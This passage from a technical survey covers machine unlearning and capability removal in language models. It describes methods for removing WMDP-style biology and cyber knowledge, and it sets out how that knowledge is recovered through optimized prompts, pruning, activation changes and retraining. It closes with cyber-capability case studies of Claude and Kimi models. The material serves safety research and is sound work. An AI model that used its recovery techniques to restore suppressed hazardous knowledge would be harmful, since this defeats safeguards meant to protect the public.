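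*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes the ideal unlearned model as one that scores about 25% on WMDP, the score expected from guessing, and matches the original model's score on MMLU. In the paper's comparison, gradient ascent brought WMDP scores close to 25% but also substantially reduced MMLU scores.

An early version of RMU, which Li and colleagues called CUT, came much closer to this ideal. Instead of a random vector, it used the difference between the model's activations when it was told it was a novice and when it was told it was an expert. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, CUT reduced accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity. Average accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the losses were larger in subjects close to the target. Accuracy held up in college biology and computer science but fell greatly in virology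 and computer security, where the questions cover introductory material that the researchers had wanted to keep.

### Where unlearning withstands prompting

Li and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was still in the unlearned model. They trained linear probes to pick the right answer from the model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for text that would draw out the answers. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original version of Yi, a 34-billion-parameter model, but had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps on the unlearned version. This search covered just one question from each of the two subjects.

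*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* made a broader comparison of eight methods on three model families, with mixed results. RMU and TAR, the tamper-resistant training covered earlier, resisted the attacks. ELM did not, and in one case adding irrelevant filler text to the question raised accuracy to 57.3%. The models' written answers agreed closely with the probabilities they gave to each option, so answer formatting was generally not hiding knowledge. TAR's good result calls for some caution because TAR looked much weaker in the outside tests by Qi and colleagues.

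The limits of a prompting test are clearest when compared with a test that alters the same model internally. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports both for RMU. The table gives accuracy on WMDP.

| State of the model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.5% | 44.3% |
| After RMU | 28.0% | 28.6% |
| After RMU, with optimized prompts | 27.4% | 30.4% |
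| After RMU, with selected weights pruned | 53.9% | 40.6% |
| After RMU, with internal states altered | 61.2% | 39.8% |

Optimized prompts recovered almost nothing from a model unlearned with RMU, while changing the model's internal states recovered about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy in biology. Che and colleagues saw the same gap with rerouting. RMU can therefore be a strong safeguard against people who can only send requests, even though most of the knowledge is still in the weights. Small changes to the method also matter, since optimized prompts raised the biology score of a variant called Adaptive RMU from 29.4% to 41.3%.

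### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that the true year had been 1949, and that a model had learned this and then unlearned it. If unlearning removes the fact completely, nobody could tell from the final weights which of the two years the model had originally learned. With Y as the answer, θ as the weights before unlearning and U as the unlearning procedure, the condition is

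I( U(θ) ; Y ) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Mutual information of this kind is impractical to calculate for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a recovery test. They collect facts that give no clues about one another and split them at random into two groups, T and V. They make the model unlearn both groups, retrain it on T alone, and test it on V. Retraining on T can't teach the model the facts in V, so the test can distinguish recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge. But if unlearning only made the model suppress a whole class of facts, retraining on some of them might lift the suppression from the rest.

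The test used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts. Three came from pretraining: the years of major 20th-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little overlap, and 785 WMDP questions left after removing near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill. The fourth was random birth years for invented people, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning. Each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on randomly chosen wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5%.

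Unlearning used plain statements, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice with the format. To allow for this, Deeb and Roger gave the original model the same retraining and compared the two:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

For the facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. On the historical dates, retraining brought back most of what had been forgotten, even after RMU was strengthened until accuracy on the retained material dropped to 25%.

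Recovery rates overstate how much knowledge returns, because random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* repeats the test on Llama 3.1 8B and gives exact scores. The original model answered 57.6% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. RMU reduced this to 28.7%, and retraining on four-fifths of the facts raised accuracy on the remaining fifth to 54.6%. The recovery rate is therefore 54.6 ÷ 57.6, or 95%, though this is not quite Deeb and Roger's ratio because the original model here was not retrained. Guessing alone would give a rate of 25 ÷ 57.6, or 43%. Subtracting the 25 points for guessing from both scores lowers the recovery rate to 29.6 ÷ 32.6, or 91%. The same correction would lower a recovery rate of 88% to about 79% for a model that originally scored 60%, which is still far too high to claim that the knowledge was gone.

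On the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers were below 35%. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, which scored at most 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, as a similar model did in another of their experiments, those two methods left a model little better at recovering the birthdays than one that had never learned them.

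Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so later training can easily undo it. Their evidence comes from one set of facts, and the result depended on how they built it. An earlier version accidentally listed a few names twice, with different birthdays, and retraining then did recover the information. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about TOFU and similar benchmarks, which also fine-tune a model on invented facts and then test methods for removing them. A method could pass such a benchmark but fail to remove knowledge from pretraining.

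They also checked that their test could detect facts that unlearning had hidden while leaving similar facts accessible. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, using the other birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set but stayed at 82% on the retain set. The first half had not changed, so it certainly still contained the forgotten birthdays, and retraining quickly brought accuracy on the forget set back to 83%.

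A low recovery rate would not prove that the knowledge was removed, though. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The test also can't measure the loss of a general skill such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into parts so that learning some of them doesn't help with the rest.

### A comparison with models that never saw the data

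In *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied small image classifiers, because at that size it takes little compute to train a comparison model that never saw the forget set. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They trained a network on all of these images, tried to unlearn 10% of the images in one class, and then fine-tuned the network on the retained images alone.

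When the forget set consisted of unusual pictures of airplanes, unlearning reduced accuracy on them to around 50%. Fine-tuning on the retained images, without any of the forgotten pictures, then raised that accuracy to nearly 100% for a wide variety of unlearning methods, including the circuit-breaker loss. A network trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures also scored about 50% on them, but the same fine-tuning did not improve its score. The recovered accuracy must therefore have come from traces of the forgotten pictures in the unlearned networks.

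The pictures had to be unusual because any network that has seen enough airplanes will recognize a typical one. Unlearning typical pictures therefore made little difference, and the unlearned networks behaved much like networks trained without those pictures.

In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, this experiment tests untraining, not the removal of the concept of an airplane. Its networks are also far smaller than language models. But it includes a control that most studies of language models lack, a network that never saw the data, and compared with that control the usual methods clearly failed. An unlearned network can match the control's accuracy on the forget set and still be very different internally.

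### Stored facts and the way the model retrieves them

Experiments inside language models give some idea of what unlearning changes. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used gradient difference and direct preference optimization to make Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B each forget ten well-known concepts like "Harry Potter". They then restored one part of the original model at a time and measured how far the answers returned to normal.

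The parts were the neurons' value vectors, which hold the stored content, the coefficients that set how much of each vector a neuron adds, and the attention states. Hong and colleagues score recovery as

KRS = 1 − (difference from the original after restoring) / (difference from the original before restoring)

where the difference is the mean squared gap between the two models' output scores over the next 30 tokens. A score of 0 means that restoring the part did nothing, and 1 means that the model behaves exactly like the original.

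Restoring the value vectors gave scores below 0.001 for every choice of layers. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring the coefficients and the attention states together gave more than 0.9. Unlearning had barely changed the stored content, so restoring the original made no difference. It had mostly changed which content the model retrieved, which matches what Lee, Bai and colleagues found for toxic text in GPT-2.

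Part of this recovery comes from outside the unlearned model, because the restored coefficients carry information about what the original model would have retrieved. But that information would be of little use if the unlearned model's value vectors no longer held the content. A more serious limitation is that the experiment covered only two methods, neither of which was NPO or RMU.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, covered eight methods and 150 unlearned models, and their results suggest that erasure is partial. They start with a full model that knows a fact. First they replace its activations at one layer with those of a model that never learned the fact, and record how much the log-probability of the right answer falls, Δ₁. Then they do the same with activations from the unlearned model, which gives Δ₂. The layer's score is

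erasure = Δ₂ / Δ₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1

In one example, Δ₁ was 1.299 and Δ₂ was 0.299, so the score was 0.23. The full model could still recover most of the fact from the unlearned model's activations. A standard tool that translates activations directly into words had classified the same layer as completely erased, apparently because unlearning had changed the information into a form the tool could not decode.

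Averaged over layers and facts, the best configurations of RMU and NPO had erasure scores of 0.667 and 0.619, compared with 0.251 for training a model to answer "I don't know". All three were below 0.77, the score that best separated models trained without the facts from models trained with them, so they fell on the side of the models trained with the facts. In one of the "I don't know" models, erasure reached 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but stayed below 0.05 for names, titles and other facts. "I don't know" nearly contradicts a yes but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name, and for names the training changed only the output.

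These scores come from a one-billion-parameter model tested on TOFU's invented authors. Given Deeb and Roger's findings on facts added by fine-tuning, unlearning could well erase knowledge from pretraining less deeply.

### Whether recovered answers are genuine

Most recovery figures for language models count correct answers on a multiple-choice test, and a model can pick the right answer without understanding the question. A small 2026 analysis of unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B also examined the models' explanations. Removing a direction from the activations of an RMU model had raised its WMDP biology score from 28.0% to 53.9%, but only 40% of the answers that changed came with reasoning that supported the correct option. For a variant of RMU, the figure was 47%. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the choice, made no sense or failed to support it.

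This is a fair objection to reading 53.9% as the return of expert knowledge. Le and colleagues found a similar gap between the answer letters a model favored and what it wrote freely. But the analysis also found that the reasoning supported only 63% and 60% of the answers that the two unlearned models had gotten right all along. Unlearning, or the damage that came with it, had made the models' explanations unreliable in general. The reasoning therefore supported recovered answers less often than other correct answers, but the difference was smaller than the 40% suggests.

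Even after the discount, the results don't support the claim that RMU removed the knowledge. Forty percent of the RMU model's 26-point gain is about 10 points, which is still more than a model without the knowledge should gain from having a direction removed from its activations. In the same analysis, fine-tuning the RMU model on school mathematics, which is unrelated to biology, raised its WMDP score from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the 73.2% it scored before unlearning. Its MMLU score fell slightly, so a general improvement can't explain the rise.

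General improvement probably explains much of the recovery in a model unlearned by gradient difference. After the mathematics training, its WMDP score rose by 28 points, while its MMLU score rose by 30 from the level of guessing. Before the fine-tuning, the model was too badly damaged for tests to reveal its knowledge of any subject. Researchers who report recovery should therefore give a general score alongside the WMDP score and read a sample of written answers. Without those, a recovered score of 60% on WMDP shows that information about the right options survived, but not that the model could help anyone use it.

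### Attempts at lasting unlearning

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which surveys work up to mid-2026, concludes that no family of methods it reviews achieves true forgetting. It describes gradient ascent as further training that leaves the underlying representations largely intact, rather than a reversal of the original training. Several groups have tried to make the effects of unlearning last by choosing more carefully which parts of the model to change.

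Sharpness-aware training looks for weights at which unlearning survives small disturbances. Instead of minimizing the forget loss L_f at the current weights, it minimizes the worst value nearby:

minimize over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_f(θ + δ)

The change δ simulates the first steps of someone else's fine-tuning, and ρ limits its size. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tested this addition with three unlearning losses. The addition sometimes reduced recovery slightly, but the benefit was inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability. One reason may be that real retraining moves the weights further than the small changes the method simulates.

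The same paper offers an explanation for why knowledge returns so easily. It sorts the directions in which a model's activations vary, from those with the most variation to those with the least. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and examples share them widely. Unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions, and retraining reverses those changes first. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change that n steps of retraining undo along direction k is about

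1 − exp(−c σ_k² n)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If c σ_k² is 0.5, ten steps undo more than 99% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of that variance, ten steps undo about 5%.

The paper's remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training has to work on the minor ones. The researchers combined it with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of a layer's neurons toward a right angle with their original values, and CIR removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

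| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MCU did very little for RMU alone, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement. But the full combination had only 31.6% accuracy after retraining, with almost no loss on MMLU. Accuracy after retraining was also low on biology (26.4%) and historical dates (30.9%). These scores are close to what Deeb and Roger's model reached on birthdays it had never seen. The facts differ, so the match is only suggestive, but by this test no earlier method in this section came as close to removing knowledge learned in pretraining.

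It is uncertain whether the result would hold up under other tests, because the paper concentrates on retraining and leaves prompting attacks to future work. TAR also looked strong until outside researchers tested it.

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which is to deliberately push the weights away from their original values. They had found that the image classifiers that resisted recovery had ended up further from their original weights. The methods they designed to increase this distance resisted recovery better than existing ones. TAR, applied as a second phase after ordinary unlearning, added no resistance.

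Distance can be a misleading guide, however, because random damage also moves the weights a long way. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that it matters more which weights change. For each weight they compute two importance scores from the strength of its input on the forget set, x_f, and on the retain set, x_r:

F = |W| · x_f / x_r and R = |W| · x_r / x_f

They then compare both with D, the squared change that unlearning made to the weights:

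FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

The forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) is high when unlearning has changed the weights that matter mostly for forgotten material and left the rest unchanged. These changes should survive fine-tuning on ordinary text, because fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to its input. If the input is close to zero on that text, the weight will hardly move. The changes are less likely to last if the fine-tuning data include forgotten material, because the inputs then become active again.

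Chen and colleagues tested the idea on TOFU. They retrained 30 usable unlearned models on forgotten and retained material together. The rank correlation with the amount of recovery was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be perfect prediction. Without the models made by their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10, so FRAG's success did not depend on that method.

That method, forget-retain pruning, zeroes the weights that score high on F and low on R. The table compares it with RMU on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 58.3% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and 78.8% on MMLU before unlearning. The retraining used only retained material, so it was a weaker test than Deeb and Roger's.

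| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Forget-retain pruning | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

Retraining recovered none of the knowledge that pruning removed. But the pruned model still answered about 42% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing, and its MMLU score fell by 12 points. Pruning had permanently removed roughly half of the model's measurable cybersecurity knowledge, and anyone could still get the rest by asking.

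## Can an ability be kept out of the weights?

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge, and most methods leave traces that let further training recover it. A developer could instead prevent the model from learning the material, or build new weights that lack it. Researchers have tried filtering the pretraining data, training a fresh model on the outputs of an unlearned one, and confining the knowledge to parameters they can later delete. AI companies have also left some cyber training out of recent models, with less clear results.

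### Filtering the pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 study by the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, tested whether filtering could keep models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning the biology knowledge that WMDP measures. Similar open studies had used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

The filter had two stages. First, a language model compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and software let through any document with fewer than two of them. This check took little computing and cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled examples, then determined which of the rest to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

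The researchers trained one model on unfiltered data and others on filtered data, each for 550 billion tokens. The strong filter used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter was the same for pretraining but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96% of documents.

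Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the researchers discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second test that never shows the model the options together, and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. The 46% score is also a reason for caution about the unlearning studies, which mostly treat 25% as the score of a model that knows nothing.

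The filtered models scored no better than chance on this second test, and their general abilities showed no decline. They scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, though circuit breakers lowered the score further.

Filtering's main advantage was that later fine-tuning did less to restore the hazardous knowledge. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, over ten times more than the safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid the circuit breakers.

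A filtered model is close to the control that most unlearning studies lack, a model that never learned the subject. Its slow recovery therefore shows roughly how much training it takes to teach the subject, which is not very much. The 305 million tokens amount to about 0.06% of the original training data, and each run took around 17 hours on two processors. The researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training documents to be the main obstacle, since producing WMDP and its data sets cost over $200,000. So an ability can meet this report's definition of removal and still be taught to the model by someone who has the right documents.

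The researchers also tried to misinform the models by adding false biology documents to the last stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology taught the models shortcuts for answering the test.

### When the missing facts are in the prompt

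A model trained on filtered data can still read information in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tests what this allows with 1,000 questions written from abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer.

The filtered models did well on the open-book test. They lacked the facts but could still find an answer in a passage, so supplying the facts restored their performance. Circuit breakers lowered performance on this test more, because they disrupt the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. Combining them with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no model resisted fine-tuning followed by an open-book test.

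How much this matters depends on where the facts come from. If a model can find them with a web search, so can the user, and the researchers argue that the model then adds little. They probably underestimate how much it adds in a long task, where the user may not know what to search for or how to combine the results. Their argument is more convincing for a single question with a published answer.

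### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one's outputs

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, but a developer with a finished model could use distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Companies already use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that it can also keep unwanted abilities out of the student.

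The researchers began with an experiment on ideal unlearning. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's predictions almost exactly, and did the same with a student that started from random weights. All three models now behaved alike, but when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the other two learned it. A second experiment, in which the unwanted ability was multiplication and division, gave the same result.

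The bilingual model matched a model that had never trained on Korean, yet much of its Korean was still in the weights. This is strong evidence that no comparison of ordinary outputs can show that an ability has been removed. The student with random weights had no hidden Korean ability, because it learned everything from a teacher that had none.

A real developer has no oracle, so Lee, Foote and colleagues replaced it with an unlearned model. For each text x, the student minimizes the KL divergence between the teacher's next-token predictions and its own:

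D_KL( π_teacher(· | x) ‖ π_student(· | x) )

The teacher still has the unwanted ability in its weights, but its outputs no longer show it, and the student is trained only on those outputs. Students relearned the ability more slowly than their teachers with all three unlearning methods the researchers tried, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The benefit depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, distillation helped less after RMU, which left 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method.

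### Paying for robustness with computing

Training a student from random weights costs nearly as much as pretraining. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old model survives. At α = 0, nothing changes. If α and β are both 1, the student starts from random weights. For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 that draws a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35.

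The researchers measured UNDO's robustness as the share of the gap between ordinary unlearning and data filtering that it closed. Suppose that, after the same attack, an ordinary unlearned model recovers to 80% accuracy, a filtered model reaches 20%, and the UNDO model reaches 35%. UNDO has closed 45 points of the 60-point gap, so its robustness is 0.75.

More damage (a higher α) gave more robustness but took longer to repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, meaningful improvement required an α of about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

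The results on real hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with α = 0.25 and no noise, so they damaged the model only by shrinking every weight by a quarter. UNDO slowed relearning of the WMDP material in every configuration, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance. The researchers blame insufficient repair, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. That explanation is plausible but untested, and testing it would require far more computing.

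### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

The third approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but controls where in the network the learning happens. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, so examples on a chosen subject mainly change a designated region of the network. After training, the developer deletes that region.

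The method has an advantage over filtering when some dangerous documents are not labeled. Once a region has specialized in a subject, it also becomes active on unlabeled text about that subject and reduces the model's errors there. Training then pushes the rest of the network less to learn the same thing. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's internal state, and that position also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

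Their largest test used a 700-million-parameter model and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the region at first damaged the whole model, and it hurt predictions of ordinary text slightly more than those of hazardous biology. The researchers repaired the model with a little ordinary training and then retrained it on two hazardous documents. Its average error remained 0.182 above the original level on hazardous biology and 0.032 above it on ordinary text, which means it gave the right next token about 17% and 3% less probability than before, respectively. The knowledge had partly separated, but the model was still far from ignorant of virology.

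Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by blocking the weight updates directly. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Each type of text followed its own rule:

| Text | Forward calculation | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled biology | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
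| Labeled as other subjects | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabeled | Whole network | All weights |

While the model trains on other subjects, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero so that the model learns to work without them. At the end of training, the developer sets them to zero permanently.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on biology until its error matched that of a model trained on all of Wikipedia. The strict filter in the table also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

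| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 13 million tokens |
| Filter for biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Reserved weights, deleted | 92 million tokens |

The data set contained about 137 million tokens of biology text, or 3.7% of its 3.7 billion tokens. Recovery after deletion therefore took about two-thirds as much biology text as Wikipedia had originally supplied, while recovery after RMU took about a tenth. Part of the difference may be due to a weaker model, since reserving weights had the same effect as training with 5% to 6% less computing. When Shilov and colleagues adjusted for this, the later part of the recovery resembled recovery after ordinary filtering.

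They measured absorption in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. Spanish was the unwanted subject, and they left 144 million tokens of it unlabeled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as one trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

### One model with removable modules

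The latest version of the method adds separate modules to the network. In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, described GRAM, which gives each layer a large core and a small module for each sensitive subject. The output of a layer is

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. In the main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. A text on virology always trained the virology module and also trained the core half the time.

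The researchers score a model by its compute ratio, the fraction of full training it takes an ordinary model to reach the same error. A model with a ratio of 0.6 on virology predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Even a model that has never read any virology will score above zero, because general knowledge of English helps it predict any text.

With complete labels, GRAM nearly matched filtering in an 800-million-parameter model, using one training run instead of five. When half the training data had no labels, its ratio on the unwanted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Filtering doesn't keep unlabeled virology out of the model, while GRAM's modules absorb much of it. As model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, models with a subject removed fell further behind the ordinary model on that subject and became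 harder to retrain. However, the retraining used only about half a million tokens, 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*, so it was a much easier test.

A developer can use a GRAM module to block an ability or to come close to removing it. If a company runs the model itself and switches off the virology module for most customers, the ability stays in the model's weights, and turning the module's strength from zero back to one restores it to its normal level. If the company deletes the module before publishing the weights, anyone who downloads them has to teach the model virology again. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives the post-training that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant.

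### Cyber ability in Claude models

Deployed models are much larger, and the companies that build them publish less about the training. The clearest cases concern hacking. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities during training, as ITPro reported. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's reading of the model's system card, describes its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, although it was more capable overall. Anthropic's efforts may have worked, or the upgrade may have happened to improve other skills instead. Telling which would require a comparison with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without those efforts.

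Anthropic took a simpler approach with its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and avoided training them on cyber tasks, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Opus 5 still improved substantially at these tasks, which Anthropic attributes to greater general ability. The table compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5, using figures collected by the security company MindFort.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
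|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: flaws found | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets fully exploited | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts that produced a full exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: average steps toward an exploit | 10.14 | 10.80 |

Opus 5 was almost as good at finding flaws. On two of the three tests, it was well behind at turning them into working attacks, but on the third, ExploitBench, the difference was small.

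The comparison with Opus 4.8 is more informative because Anthropic had kept cyber tasks out of the training of both models. The skill still improved in one generation, with the Firefox success rate rising about sixfold from 8.8% and the ExploitBench average nearly doubling from 5.56.

Avoiding cyber tasks is a weaker measure than filtering, because a model may still encounter text about security in pretraining and practice on ordinary bugs when it learns to program. The Opus results are therefore weak evidence of what a thorough filter could do. Anthropic evidently didn't think avoiding these tasks was enough, since classifiers still block exploit writing and penetration testing on Opus 5.

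### Cyber ability in Kimi models

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had more reason to change the model itself, because its Kimi models are open-weight. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed cyberattack material from the new model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the 33% scored by the previous model, Kimi K3.

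The new model gained 48 points over its predecessor without the material and would have gained 57.5 with it. Removing the material therefore prevented about a sixth of the improvement, and the rest came from other training. Some relevant material may have escaped removal, but the pattern resembles that of Opus 5.

The case also doesn't test pretraining filters. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which included much more reinforcement learning. If so, the new model still had whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining, and the additional training may have taught it to use that knowledge.

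UK AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5, according to results published by NIST, the US standards agency. Refusal is an unlikely cause of Kimi K3's weaker performance, because its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the cause. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Fable's filters block advanced hacking requests, so its outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 would be an accidental and much larger version of the experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues, with a filter in place of unlearning. But this explanation is conjecture, and the model may just have been trained less on long attacks.

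According to Maier, Moonshot promised to publish the weights by November 4. Anyone who downloads them can then train the model further. The 81% score is for the model before such training. A recovery test would have to measure how many training examples it takes to regain the missing 9.5 points.

### Facts and composed skills

These cases suggest that developers can leave specific facts out of a model, but that skills built from general abilities return. *Deep Ignorance* proposes a related distinction between precise scientific knowledge and tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. The knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of it. The tendencies don't depend on precise knowledge, and earlier studies found that filtering for them sometimes made models less resistant to attack.

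A simple calculation shows why a composed skill might return. Suppose that an attack takes n steps and the model succeeds at each with probability p. If the steps are independent, then

P(success) = pⁿ

If a model's chance of completing each step of a ten-step task rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the whole task rises from 11% to 60%. That is about the size of the jump in Firefox exploits between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. No step has to involve special training in hacking, since reading code, forming a hypothesis and checking it are also parts of ordinary programming.

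The same formula could explain the gap between finding and exploiting flaws. If one model has p = 0.95 and another has p = 0.98, they succeed 86% and 94% of the time on a three-step task, but 36% and 67% of the time on a twenty-step task. If exploiting a flaw takes more steps than finding one, a slight difference in general ability could produce most of the gap in the test results. Mythos 5 might also have had specialized training that Opus 5 lacked, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the published scores.

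A model can't always use general skill to fill in a missing fact, such as which of two equally plausible mutations an experiment found. But it can work out many facts from others. Cloud and colleagues warn that general biology contains much of what a weapon maker would need, so a narrow filter might leave enough for a model to reconstruct the rest, and a broad one would make the model useless at biology.

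Some of the laboratory evidence goes against the hypothesis. Multiplication is a skill that can be built from addition, but the arithmetic model that Lee, Foote and colleagues trained only on addition and subtraction was slow to learn it. Writing Lisp is also a skill that draws on general programming, but the GRAM models with sensitive subjects removed fell further behind on those subjects as model size increased. The gap should have narrowed if general ability had been rebuilding the missing skills.

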